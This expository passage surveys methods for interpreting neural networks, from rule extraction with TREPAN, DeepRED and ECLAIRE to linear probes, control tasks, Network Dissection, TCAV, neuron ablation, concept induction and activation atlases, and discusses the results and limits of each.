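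### Opening the network or querying it

NeuroRule is a *decompositional* method, meaning that it finds rules for individual hidden and output neurons and then combines them. A *pedagogical* method learns rules only from the network's inputs and outputs. *Eclectic* methods use some information from inside the network, but their rules map inputs directly to outputs. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed this division in 1995, and *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a systematic review of 89 papers, still uses it.

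Many early methods of both main types searched through possible rules and tested each one against the network. A rule can require each yes-or-no input to be on or off, or ignore it, so n inputs give 3ⁿ possible if-parts, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), Craven and Shavlik proposed learning the rules from examples instead, since a network can label new examples on demand.

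Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, developed this idea into TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree from a network's answers. An ordinary tree runs short of data towards the bottom, because each test splits the remaining records into smaller groups. At each branch, TREPAN makes up new records that satisfy all the tests so far, asks the network to classify them, and chooses the next test from at least 1,000 cases. It grows the tree where it expects the largest gain, by expanding the branch with the highest value of

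(share of records that reach the branch) × (1 − share on which tree and network agree).

A test can also take the form "at least two of these three conditions", which would take several ordinary rules to express.

TREPAN draws each attribute separately from its distribution in the training data, so some of the records it makes up are implausible. With Lu and colleagues' data, it would create people who earn 90,000 and also receive a commission. *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, 2017) warns that a network's response to such records may be meaningless, and that capturing it can complicate the rules without improving them. The paper cites a comparison of TREPAN variants in which the variant that made up no records did best.

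TREPAN extracts rules by querying a network from outside, without using its hidden activations, which makes it a useful control for methods that use them. If TREPAN's rules are just as good as those from another method, using the activations has not improved them.

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Comparing such methods requires three scores. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the rules give the correct answer. *Fidelity* is the share in which they give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. *Comprehensibility* is harder to measure, and researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in them.

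Suppose a network classifies five red and five brown mushrooms, and labels only the red ones poisonous. In fact four of the red ones and one of the brown ones are poisonous, so the network is right about eight. The rule "if red, then poisonous" matches the network on all ten, so it has a fidelity of 100 per cent, but its accuracy is 80 per cent. Now suppose only the five poisonous mushrooms have a ring on the stem. The rule "if ringed, then poisonous" has an accuracy of 100 per cent but a fidelity of 80 per cent. It is more useful for picking mushrooms, but it is a worse description of the network. High fidelity does not guarantee a useful explanation either. A list of ten rules, each describing one mushroom in full and repeating the network's answer, would have perfect fidelity on these ten without explaining how the network classifies them.

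The same split appears in TREPAN's results. On a heart disease dataset, its trees were right in 81.8 per cent of test cases and agreed with the networks in 94.1 per cent. On DNA promoters (stretches where a cell begins to copy a gene), the trees were right more often, in 87.6 per cent of cases, but agreed with the networks in only 85.7 per cent. Because each task has two possible answers, these figures and the networks' own accuracy determine how many mistakes the trees and networks shared. The heart trees repeated about nine in ten of the networks' errors, and the promoter trees only about four in ten. The promoter trees therefore identify promoters reasonably well but are a poor guide to the networks' errors.

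On all four datasets that Craven and Shavlik tested, TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference on the promoters dataset was not statistically significant. So even someone interested only in the data can get better rules by training a network and extracting the rules from it.

Fidelity is an average over a sample, so a rule can score 99 per cent and still fail on an important case. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) counts a rule as true only if it holds for every possible input, and analyses how much computation it takes to check this. *Prophecy*, the tool that infers rules from activations, can check its rules either way, statistically or by connecting to Marabou, a program that proves properties of networks.

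### Through several hidden layers

NeuroRule assumes a single hidden layer, as did most decompositional methods for the next two decades. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended one of them, CRED, to networks of any depth. It first learns a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. The tree's tests have the form "is neuron 2 above 0.5?", and the thresholds are set as the tree is learned, so no separate clustering is necessary. For each test, DeepRED then learns a new tree that predicts the result from the activations one layer further back. It repeats this step until the tests refer to the network's inputs. Finally, it substitutes each layer's rules into those of the next, and deletes impossible rules and redundant conditions.

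Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on an eight-input version of the XOR problem, in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs are on. This is close to the worst case for a decision tree, because knowing seven of the eight inputs doesn't help predict the answer. They hand-built a network that combines the inputs in small groups and then combines the results. Using 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on every unseen input. The black-box baseline, C4.5 trained on the same inputs and the network's answers, never did better than chance.

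DeepRED succeeded because it could learn each stage separately. For a four-input version, 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 could be enough, according to the DeepRED paper. These inputs contain all four combinations of the first two digits and all four of the last two, so a program that knows about the pairs needs no other examples. C4.5 has only four of 16 unrelated cases to learn from. Here the hidden activations clearly contained information that the sampled inputs and outputs did not show.

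The extracted rules were hardly comprehensible, however. There were 128 of them with eight conditions each. Although "Is the number odd?" is a simple concept, no shorter list of if-then rules about single inputs can express it.

The result also depended on how the network was built. González and colleagues trained fully connected networks with the same number of layers and neurons on the problem, but could not reproduce DeepRED's success. Most of the logic ended up between the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the rules never got more than half of the unseen cases right. Ordinary training had not made the networks solve the problem in stages, so DeepRED could not recover intermediate steps from them.

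On two other artificial problems, DeepRED beat the baseline where the answer depended on whether one attribute was larger than another, which a tree can't express easily, but did worse where a tree could represent the answer directly. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded the limits of 24 hours or about 10 gigabytes of memory. Only four of 21 runs finished for a network with 784 inputs that distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits, all of them after the researchers had removed some of the inputs.

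### Why large networks defeated the approach

DeepRED ran out of memory mostly while joining rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each expands into four rules about the preceding layer. Every combination makes a new rule, so one rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If each of those had only three conditions, one more layer would turn them into 4,096.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this multiplication. ECLAIRE treats the whole if-part of a hidden-layer rule as a single yes-or-no question and learns rules that answer it directly from the inputs. If four rules are enough, it produces four instead of 64. It does this for each hidden layer separately, pools the rules and predicts by a vote among them. Its running time grows polynomially with the amount of data and the size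 of the network, whereas DeepRED's grows exponentially.

They compared the methods on a simpler XOR problem, with ten inputs of which only two mattered. Four short rules would describe it completely. A variant of DeepRED produced about 9,150 rules on average, with enormous variation between runs, while ECLAIRE produced 87 and had higher fidelity. They also ran a black-box baseline, a tree trained on the network's answers to the training inputs:

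| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules | Black box: fidelity | Black box: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, ten inputs | 91.4% | 87 | 53% | 1 (a default answer) |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 94.7% | 48 | 93% | 22 |
| Breast cancer, histological type | 89.4% | 30 | 89.3% | 13 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
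| Letter recognition | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

The activations made a large difference only on XOR, and even there a method that queried the network for extra examples, as TREPAN does, might have closed some of the gap. On MiniBooNE, mining five hidden layers raised fidelity by half a percentage point but produced ten times as many rules. On letter recognition, mining the hidden layers did worse than ignoring them, and both methods fell far short of the network, which classified 95 per cent of letters correctly. ECLAIRE solved the problem of running time, but 1,485 rules are still too many for a person to take in at once.

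Rounding activations to a few values loses information. González and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by retraining networks before extracting rules. They pruned connections so that each neuron depended on fewer others, and in some networks they also pushed activations towards the two ends of their range. Their test networks had learned 20 known logical functions, so they could compare the extracted rules with those functions.

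Pruning made the intermediate rules much shorter. With a quarter of the possible inputs available for training, rules from pruned networks were more accurate on the remaining inputs than plain C4.5 for 16 of the 20 functions. But pruning left fewer neurons to represent the same logic, and those neurons used more of the values between the extremes. When the researchers allowed only a single cut in the middle of each neuron's range, the rules from pruned networks became clearly less accurate. Pushing activations to the extremes prevented this loss of accuracy, but the researchers could then remove far fewer connections. None of the variants solved the eight-input XOR problem, which had motivated the work.

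Pruning and retraining also change the network that the rules are supposed to explain. NeuroRule kept removing links as long as accuracy stayed above 90 per cent, and two networks that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on up to a fifth of records. An analyst who wants rules about the data can accept this, because the rules are judged by their accuracy on new records, but someone who has to explain a network already in use cannot, because the rules describe the altered network instead.

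El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 distinct methods in the 89 papers they reviewed. The first dates from 1988, and many followed in the 1990s. The field then declined until interest in explaining networks revived in recent years. In 1999, after nearly a decade of active research, Craven and Shavlik subtitled a working paper on rule extraction "Where Do We Go from Here?". Most of the methods in the review suit networks with at most three hidden layers. For deep networks, El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider black-box methods the most appropriate, but they warn that these methods only approximate what the network does.

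Decompositional methods also face an objection that faster algorithms would not resolve. They assume that each hidden neuron stands for something meaningful that is either present or absent. But networks often spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts, as Craven and Shavlik observed in 1997. In that case, the rules should describe patterns across groups of neurons.

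### Rules about features instead of neurons

Some later researchers looked for rules among groups of neurons and judged the rules by how well they compressed the activation data. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) replaced neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders learn. It studied the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and derived rules for when a head's output features switch on. One rule for a feature in the first layer is "if the word 'If' came earlier and the current word is 'then', the feature is on".

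About 100 rules of this type were enough to describe most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 passages with the highest activations from 100 passages with none, which left out weak activations. Each rule also covers only one component, so the rules don't describe the whole model in the way that NeuroRule's four rules described its small network.

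Other rules describe what suppresses a feature. One feature responds to the ends of web addresses, but much less if "twitter" appeared earlier in the text. Friedman and colleagues found rules of this type for more than a quarter of the features, even in the first layer. To test these rules, they added copies of the suppressing word to the start of passages that normally activated a feature, and the activation fell further with each copy. A researcher who looked only at the passages that activate a feature most strongly would probably miss such a rule, because those passages don't include the suppressed cases.

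## 2016 to 2025: checking activations for concepts chosen in advance

Rule extraction was an attempt to derive readable rules from a trained network. From 2016, many researchers instead started with a concept, such as "noun" or "striped". They collected inputs with and without it and looked for a difference in activations between the two groups. Fayyad and colleagues would have called this verification rather than discovery. Because the concept already has a name, the analyst doesn't have to guess what a pattern means, but still has to show that the concept is relevant to how the network works.

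### Linear probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a chosen concept from one layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the linear probe as a general tool for studying deep networks. For an input with the activations h, it calculates

p = softmax(W h + b)

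W contains a row of weights for each possible answer, and b contains a constant for each. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the hidden layer of the four-pixel network records that a picture is brighter on the left. A probe could give "yes" a score of twice neuron 3's activation minus 1, and "no" a fixed score of 0. For the picture with the bright left column, "yes" has a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. For the other three pictures, "yes" has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

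Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without affecting it. Their probes looked for the same categories that the network was being trained to predict. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error rate fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. The last probe received 2,048 numbers and the first only 256, but this difference doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six successive blocks that each supplied 1,024 numbers.

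This improvement comes from a change in how the information is represented, which makes the answer easier to pick out with a weighted sum. Later layers add no new information about the picture, since each receives only what the previous layers pass on. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

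Information can also be easy to read from a network that has learned nothing. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels got 8 per cent of the digits wrong. Probes deeper in the same network got only 2 per cent wrong before training, when all the weights were random. Random layers mix the pixels in so many ways that some of the mixtures happen to be useful. An untrained network is therefore an important null baseline for any probe, and Rosenberg's study of NETtalk lacked it.

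### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Bullinaria had already found that 300 neurons are enough to separate 160 words into two random groups. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this kind of check into a routine. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the first of ELMo's two context-dependent layers, choosing among 45 tags such as "adjective" and "singular noun".

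For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary. If "cat" drew the tag for adjectives, every "cat" in every sentence counted as an adjective. They then trained the same kind of probe on these arbitrary tags. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

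| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons does nearly as well on the nonsense task. It could therefore have reached much of its 97.3 per cent by memorising each word's usual tag. Its accuracy would then mainly show that the activations identify the word, which tells us little about grammar. Low selectivity leaves this possibility open but doesn't prove it. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real answers and 93.0 per cent on arbitrary ones.

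The probes' mistakes also suggest that a powerful probe can add distinctions of its own. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "proper noun" and "ends in -s" separately in the activations and then combined them. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

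Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are harder to identify there and the probe has to rely more on grammar. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The linear probe was 96.3 per cent accurate on that layer, so judged by accuracy alone, training had added almost nothing to the second layer.

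The untrained layer still had a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity doesn't show that a layer learned to encode a property. It may well be a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task. Its probe gives the language model a prompt instead of training a separate classifier on the activations. This probe scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a probe's score on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring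 how briefly a probe can encode the labels given the activations. Memorising thousands of arbitrary pairs makes the code longer, and the paper reports that the method avoids the tuning that selective probes need.

Probes remain a standard tool, and researchers have since used them to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Researchers also still use control tasks, now designed around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. To control for this, the paper trains other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. In the layers it focuses on,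 all 50 real probes beat their controls. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B led by an average of 0.284, and those for the other model studied, Qwen 2.5 7B, by 0.263.

### Naming neurons by their overlap with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested neurons one at a time in networks that classify images, whereas a probe may draw on every neuron in a layer. The paper merged several image collections into a dataset covering 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most of these concepts, people had marked exactly which pixels showed the concept.

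An image network applies the same neuron all over the picture, so each neuron produces a coarse map of activations for each image. The method sets a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all places in the dataset. It enlarges each map to the size of the image, keeps the region above the threshold, and compares this region with the region that people marked for a concept:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

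IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the method totals the pixels in the intersection and in the union over the whole dataset before dividing. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest IoU, provided the score is above 0.04. For example, if a neuron's regions cover 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 12,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.1. The neuron could then count as a lamp detector even though four-fifths of its active area lies outside any lamp. When the two regions are the same size, about 8 per cent of each must overlap to reach the 0.04 cut-off. That is far more overlap than two small regions would have by chance, but much less than the word "detector" suggests.

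The researchers therefore asked people whether the names fitted. They used AlexNet, an early and influential image network, which they had trained to recognise places. For each neuron that people could interpret, they showed raters the image patches that activated it most strongly. In the last convolutional layer (the last layer that applies each neuron across the picture), raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 91 per cent of names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 82 per cent of the human-written ones.

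*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) grouped these neurons by the type of concept they responded to. In the first layer, people could interpret 57 of 96 neurons, including 36 that responded to colours. In the last convolutional layer, they could interpret 194 of 256, including 114 that responded to objects. The training task also affected which types of neurons appeared. A network trained to add colour to greyscale pictures had almost no neurons that responded to colours, presumably because its inputs contained no colour.

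Bau and Zhou's team also tested whether single neurons are worth examining this way, a question left open by the dispute over which tables of activations are equivalent. They rotated the 256 columns of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each neuron with a random weighted combination of all of them. Rotation loses no information, since the next layer's weights could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching column fell by 80 per cent. If every direction were equally meaningful, the number should have stayed about the same.

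The rotated layer is a good null baseline because it contains the same information and is searched for the same 1,197 concepts. The neurons in the original layer matched listed concepts much better than random directions did. A direction fitted to a concept, as in a probe, could still match it better than any neuron.

### From readable to used

The first lasting limit of checking activations for chosen concepts is that a layer may contain information the rest of the network doesn't use. A high probe score or a good overlap therefore doesn't show that the network uses a concept. In the four-pixel network, for example, neuron 2 follows total brightness but has no effect on the score for "lit from above".

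Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tried to measure use directly, with a method they called TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish their activations in one layer. The *concept activation vector*, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, along which activations become more "striped". The analyst then calculates how the network's zebra score would respond to a tiny push in that direction:

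S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

In the four-pixel network, the score for "lit from above" is neuron 1 minus neuron 3, so its gradient over the three neurons is (1, 0, −1). If the concept "bright at the top" has the direction (1, 0, 0), a push along it raises the score for every picture, and TCAV gives 1. If "bright overall" has the direction (0, 1, 0), a push never changes the score, and TCAV gives 0. But training a classifier on a limited set of pictures might give (0.1, 1, 0) for "bright overall". A push would then raise the score slightly for every picture, and TCAV would give 1 because it counts only whether the effect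 is positive. With (−0.1, 1, 0), a push would slightly lower the score, and TCAV would give 0.

Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of pictures produces some direction, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures for comparison. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. If the small tilt in the brightness direction varied from run to run, the scores of 0 and 1 would average about 0.5, and the concept would fail the test. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test, while "striped" passed. The test cannot detect a tilt that stays the same in every run, so "bright overall" would pass if most of the bright examples were also lit from above.

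"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV against a known answer, using four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always right for one network and wrong to varying degrees for the others, so each network could learn to rely on the pictures, the captions or both. Accuracy on test pictures without captions showed which each network had learned to use. For cabs, accuracy remained high, so the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the balance varied between networks, and the TCAV scores varied with it. Fifty people who tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

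They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up had a relatively high score for the mildest grade, which helped to explain why the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at the mildest grade.

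### Removing neurons

A network may represent a concept without using it. Switching off the neurons that carry the concept tests this more directly than TCAV, which predicts the effect of a very small change in the activations.

An earlier finding suggested that neurons highly selective for one class might even harm a network's performance, which would make it misleading to interpret them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) responds to this finding and shows that removing such neurons seriously damages recognition of specific classes. Accuracy averaged over all classes can hide this damage, since a neuron that matters to one class in hundreds barely affects the average.

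*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied VGG-16, an image network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. It used a second network to mark 1,825 concepts in the pictures, then matched the 512 neurons of VGG-16's last convolutional layer to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron responded to aeroplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". On a separate collection of photographs, a threshold on this neuron's activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

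They then forced selected neurons to output zero, without retraining, and tested how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four neurons most important for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts, but its accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. The other scenes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene reduced accuracy at recognising that scene to an average of 53.0 per cent.

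The researchers ranked the neurons on training pictures and measured the damage on different pictures, so the result isn't an artefact of the selection. But they selected the neurons by importance and looked at their names afterwards. The experiment shows that the network depends on these neurons and that their names make sense for ski resorts, but not that "snow" describes exactly what the network gets from the first of them.

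In one experiment, researchers selected neurons by concept in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched off 20 "tree" neurons, more than half of the tree area disappeared, and the network filled in parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on "door" neurons added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. A neuron's effect thus depended on the rest of the picture, so "draws a door" only partially describes it.

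A negative result is harder to interpret, because if a network stores the same information in two directions, removing one may change nothing even though the network uses that information constantly. Bullinaria had met this problem in 1990s-style networks with more than 150 hidden neurons, where no single contribution could reverse an output. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". On a task with nested brackets, its probes were right every time, whereas control probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 24 per cent of the time. Even this result doesn't show whether the network needs the direction that the probe found.

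### Searching two million classes for a name

Network Dissection was limited to the concepts in its dataset. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University tried to widen the range of concepts with *concept induction*, a form of logical reasoning. It was developed for the Semantic Web, a project to make knowledge on the internet readable by machines. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* describes the method and tests it on an image network that distinguishes ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bathrooms and streets.

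The analysts ran 1,370 pictures through the network and recorded its last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons. For each neuron, pictures that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation became positive examples, and those that produced at most 20 per cent became negative ones. People had already tagged the objects in every picture. The method linked these tags to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, which records, for instance, that one class is a subclass of another. A reasoning program then searched for a class, or a combination of classes, that applied to all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If there was no perfect answer, it ranked the approximate ones by their coverage:

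coverage = (positive examples that fit + negative examples that don't fit) / all examples

For neuron 1, the best answer was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. Even a poor description can have high coverage, because there are usually far more negative examples than positive ones. If 95 of 100 examples are negative, a description that fits no picture has a coverage of 0.95. Every active neuron received a label with a coverage above 0.96, but many of the labels were wrong.

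The analysts treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on new pictures from a Google image search for the label. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of these pictures activated the neuron. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, give the full results, including these five:

| Label | New pictures of it that activate the neuron | Other pictures that activate the neuron |
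|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Building | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Central reservation (of a road) | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Paper towels and jar | 0% | 1.2% |

Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated. Of the other 50, 20 had their labels confirmed. The label "paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures activated its neuron.

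For each confirmed label, the analysts had kept back a fifth of the new pictures for a statistical test. The Mann-Whitney U test ranks all the activations from highest to lowest and checks whether pictures of the labelled concept tend to rank above the others. It does not require activations to follow a bell curve. All of the 20 labels except "building" passed at the 5 per cent level. The 19 that passed correspond to 38 per cent of the active neurons.

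A neuron can pass by responding more strongly to the concept than to other things, even if it often responds to those too. "Central reservation" passed easily, although 85 per cent of the other pictures also activated its neuron. Even for "crosswalk", activation is poor evidence that a picture contains one. If one picture in 20 contained a crosswalk, only about one in seven of the pictures that activated the neuron would show one. Dalal and colleagues recognise this problem and calculate error margins to estimate how often an activation indicates the labelled concept.

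They also applied the same confirmation step to labels from two other methods. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a network trained on images and text to choose labels from 20,000 common English words, had labels confirmed for 8 neurons. GPT-4, which was given the tags of the positive and negative pictures and asked what distinguished them, had labels confirmed for 27. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) had reported that concept induction had a competitive edge over earlier methods. The CLIP-Dissect result supports this, but the GPT-4 result does not.

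The count favours broad labels, however. Many of GPT-4's labels were "kitchen", "bathroom" or "living room", which are among the ten answers the network was trained to give. Neurons just before the output are almost certain to respond to those categories, so these labels are easier to confirm than "crosswalk" and less informative. People still found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than the reasoner's, but an analyst can trace each of the reasoner's labels back through the logical steps that produced it.

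In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) extended the approach to a network that sorts news stories into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. They kept the positive and negative examples but replaced the Wikipedia hierarchy and the reasoner with a simpler procedure, which picked out words distinctive of the positive stories and mapped them to nouns in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. For each neuron, GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences with the concepts and 20 without them.

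Of the 53 neurons tested, 31 had their labels confirmed on the first half of the sentences. On the second half, 25 of these reached 80 per cent again, and 23 passed the Mann-Whitney test, which is 43 per cent of all the neurons tested and close to the share for images. Some of the reported test statistics can't be right, though. For 15 neurons, the z-score is the most extreme possible with ten sentences of each kind, which requires every sentence with the concept to activate the neuron more strongly than every sentence without it. The percentages for the same neurons rule this out. For one of them, two of the ten sentences with the concept fell short of the activation threshold, while one of the ten without it exceeded it. Eight in ten against one in ten would still be a significant difference, so the error probably doesn't overturn most of the results.

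The labels were repetitive. Several neurons shared "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad", and others shared "software, code, internet". These labels are close to the network's own categories of world news and technology, so the neurons may be responding to the topic as a whole, as with GPT-4's "kitchen". The labels also reflect the period and sources of the news stories. A network trained for the same task on more recent stories would presumably get different place names in its world news labels.

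### Concepts missing from the list

The second lasting limit is that a search through a list of concepts can't find one that isn't listed. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a neuron matching an understandable concept will score badly if the dataset doesn't contain that concept. The method may also name the neuron after something similar. It named one neuron in AlexNet "crosswalk", while people who looked at the same patches wrote "horizontal lines". A neuron in GoogLeNet responded to both jets and white ellipsoids, but the method could name it after only one of them.

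Such a name can miss what a neuron responds to. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network to recognise places, a neuron that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls. They found that a neuron's old and new concepts often share colours or textures, so this neuron may have responded to a white texture both before and after retraining, and the dataset had no better word for that texture than "dog".

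Longer lists of concepts help less than their size suggests. Concept induction can choose from two million classes, but a picture is connected to them only through the objects that people tagged in it. If a neuron responds to the contrast between light and dark areas or to the arrangement of objects, no tag records that feature, and the reasoner can only report objects that happen to occur in the same pictures. The paper that introduced the method mentions this possibility. The news study used only nouns in WordNet as candidates and had to leave out some neurons because none of their distinctive words led to such a noun.

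Probes and TCAV are not limited to a fixed list of concepts, but an analyst has to think of a concept and find examples of it before testing it. This seriously limits their use for learning something new from a network, especially one that outperforms people, because the concepts most worth learning may be ones nobody has named. Kim and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that researchers look for ways to identify concepts automatically.

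## 2019 to 2025: finding clusters and rules without labels

A researcher can use an algorithm to find structure in the activation matrix and then name what it finds, as Rosenberg did with NETtalk. Between 2019 and 2025, several groups tried this on much larger networks. Some grouped the rows of the matrix to find inputs that produce similar activations in a layer, and others looked for neurons that activate together. These methods don't need inputs labelled with concepts, although several use the network's own output classes, and a person still has to interpret the results.

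### A map of a million activations

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what one layer of an image network responds to. The network, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They ran one million ImageNet pictures through it and recorded the layer's activations at one random place in each picture, away from the edges. For a layer with 512 neurons, this gives a million rows of 512 numbers.

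A program called UMAP then placed each row on a flat map, where rows with similar activations tend to be close together. Carter and colleagues laid a grid over the map and averaged the rows in each cell. A list of 512 averages is hard to interpret, so they turned each list into a picture by *feature visualisation*, which gradually adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the layer's activations point in the same direction as the average. They also labelled each cell with the output class it most supports.

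In a middle layer, one side of the map goes from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Another region shows people, and a search limited to the network's own classes would have missed it because very few ImageNet classes are about people.

They also used the map to predict how changing a picture would change the network's answer. When they compared the cells supporting "grey whale" with those supporting "great white shark", one of the shark cells seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. They pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". They then tried ten patches for each of several comparisons on 1,000 images. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in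 five cases, or one in two when they could choose the best corner and size. As a control, they used patches of random noise to check whether a patch worked only by covering part of the picture. This is stronger evidence than the map alone, though they chose the examples themselves and warn that not every comparison yields a patch that works.

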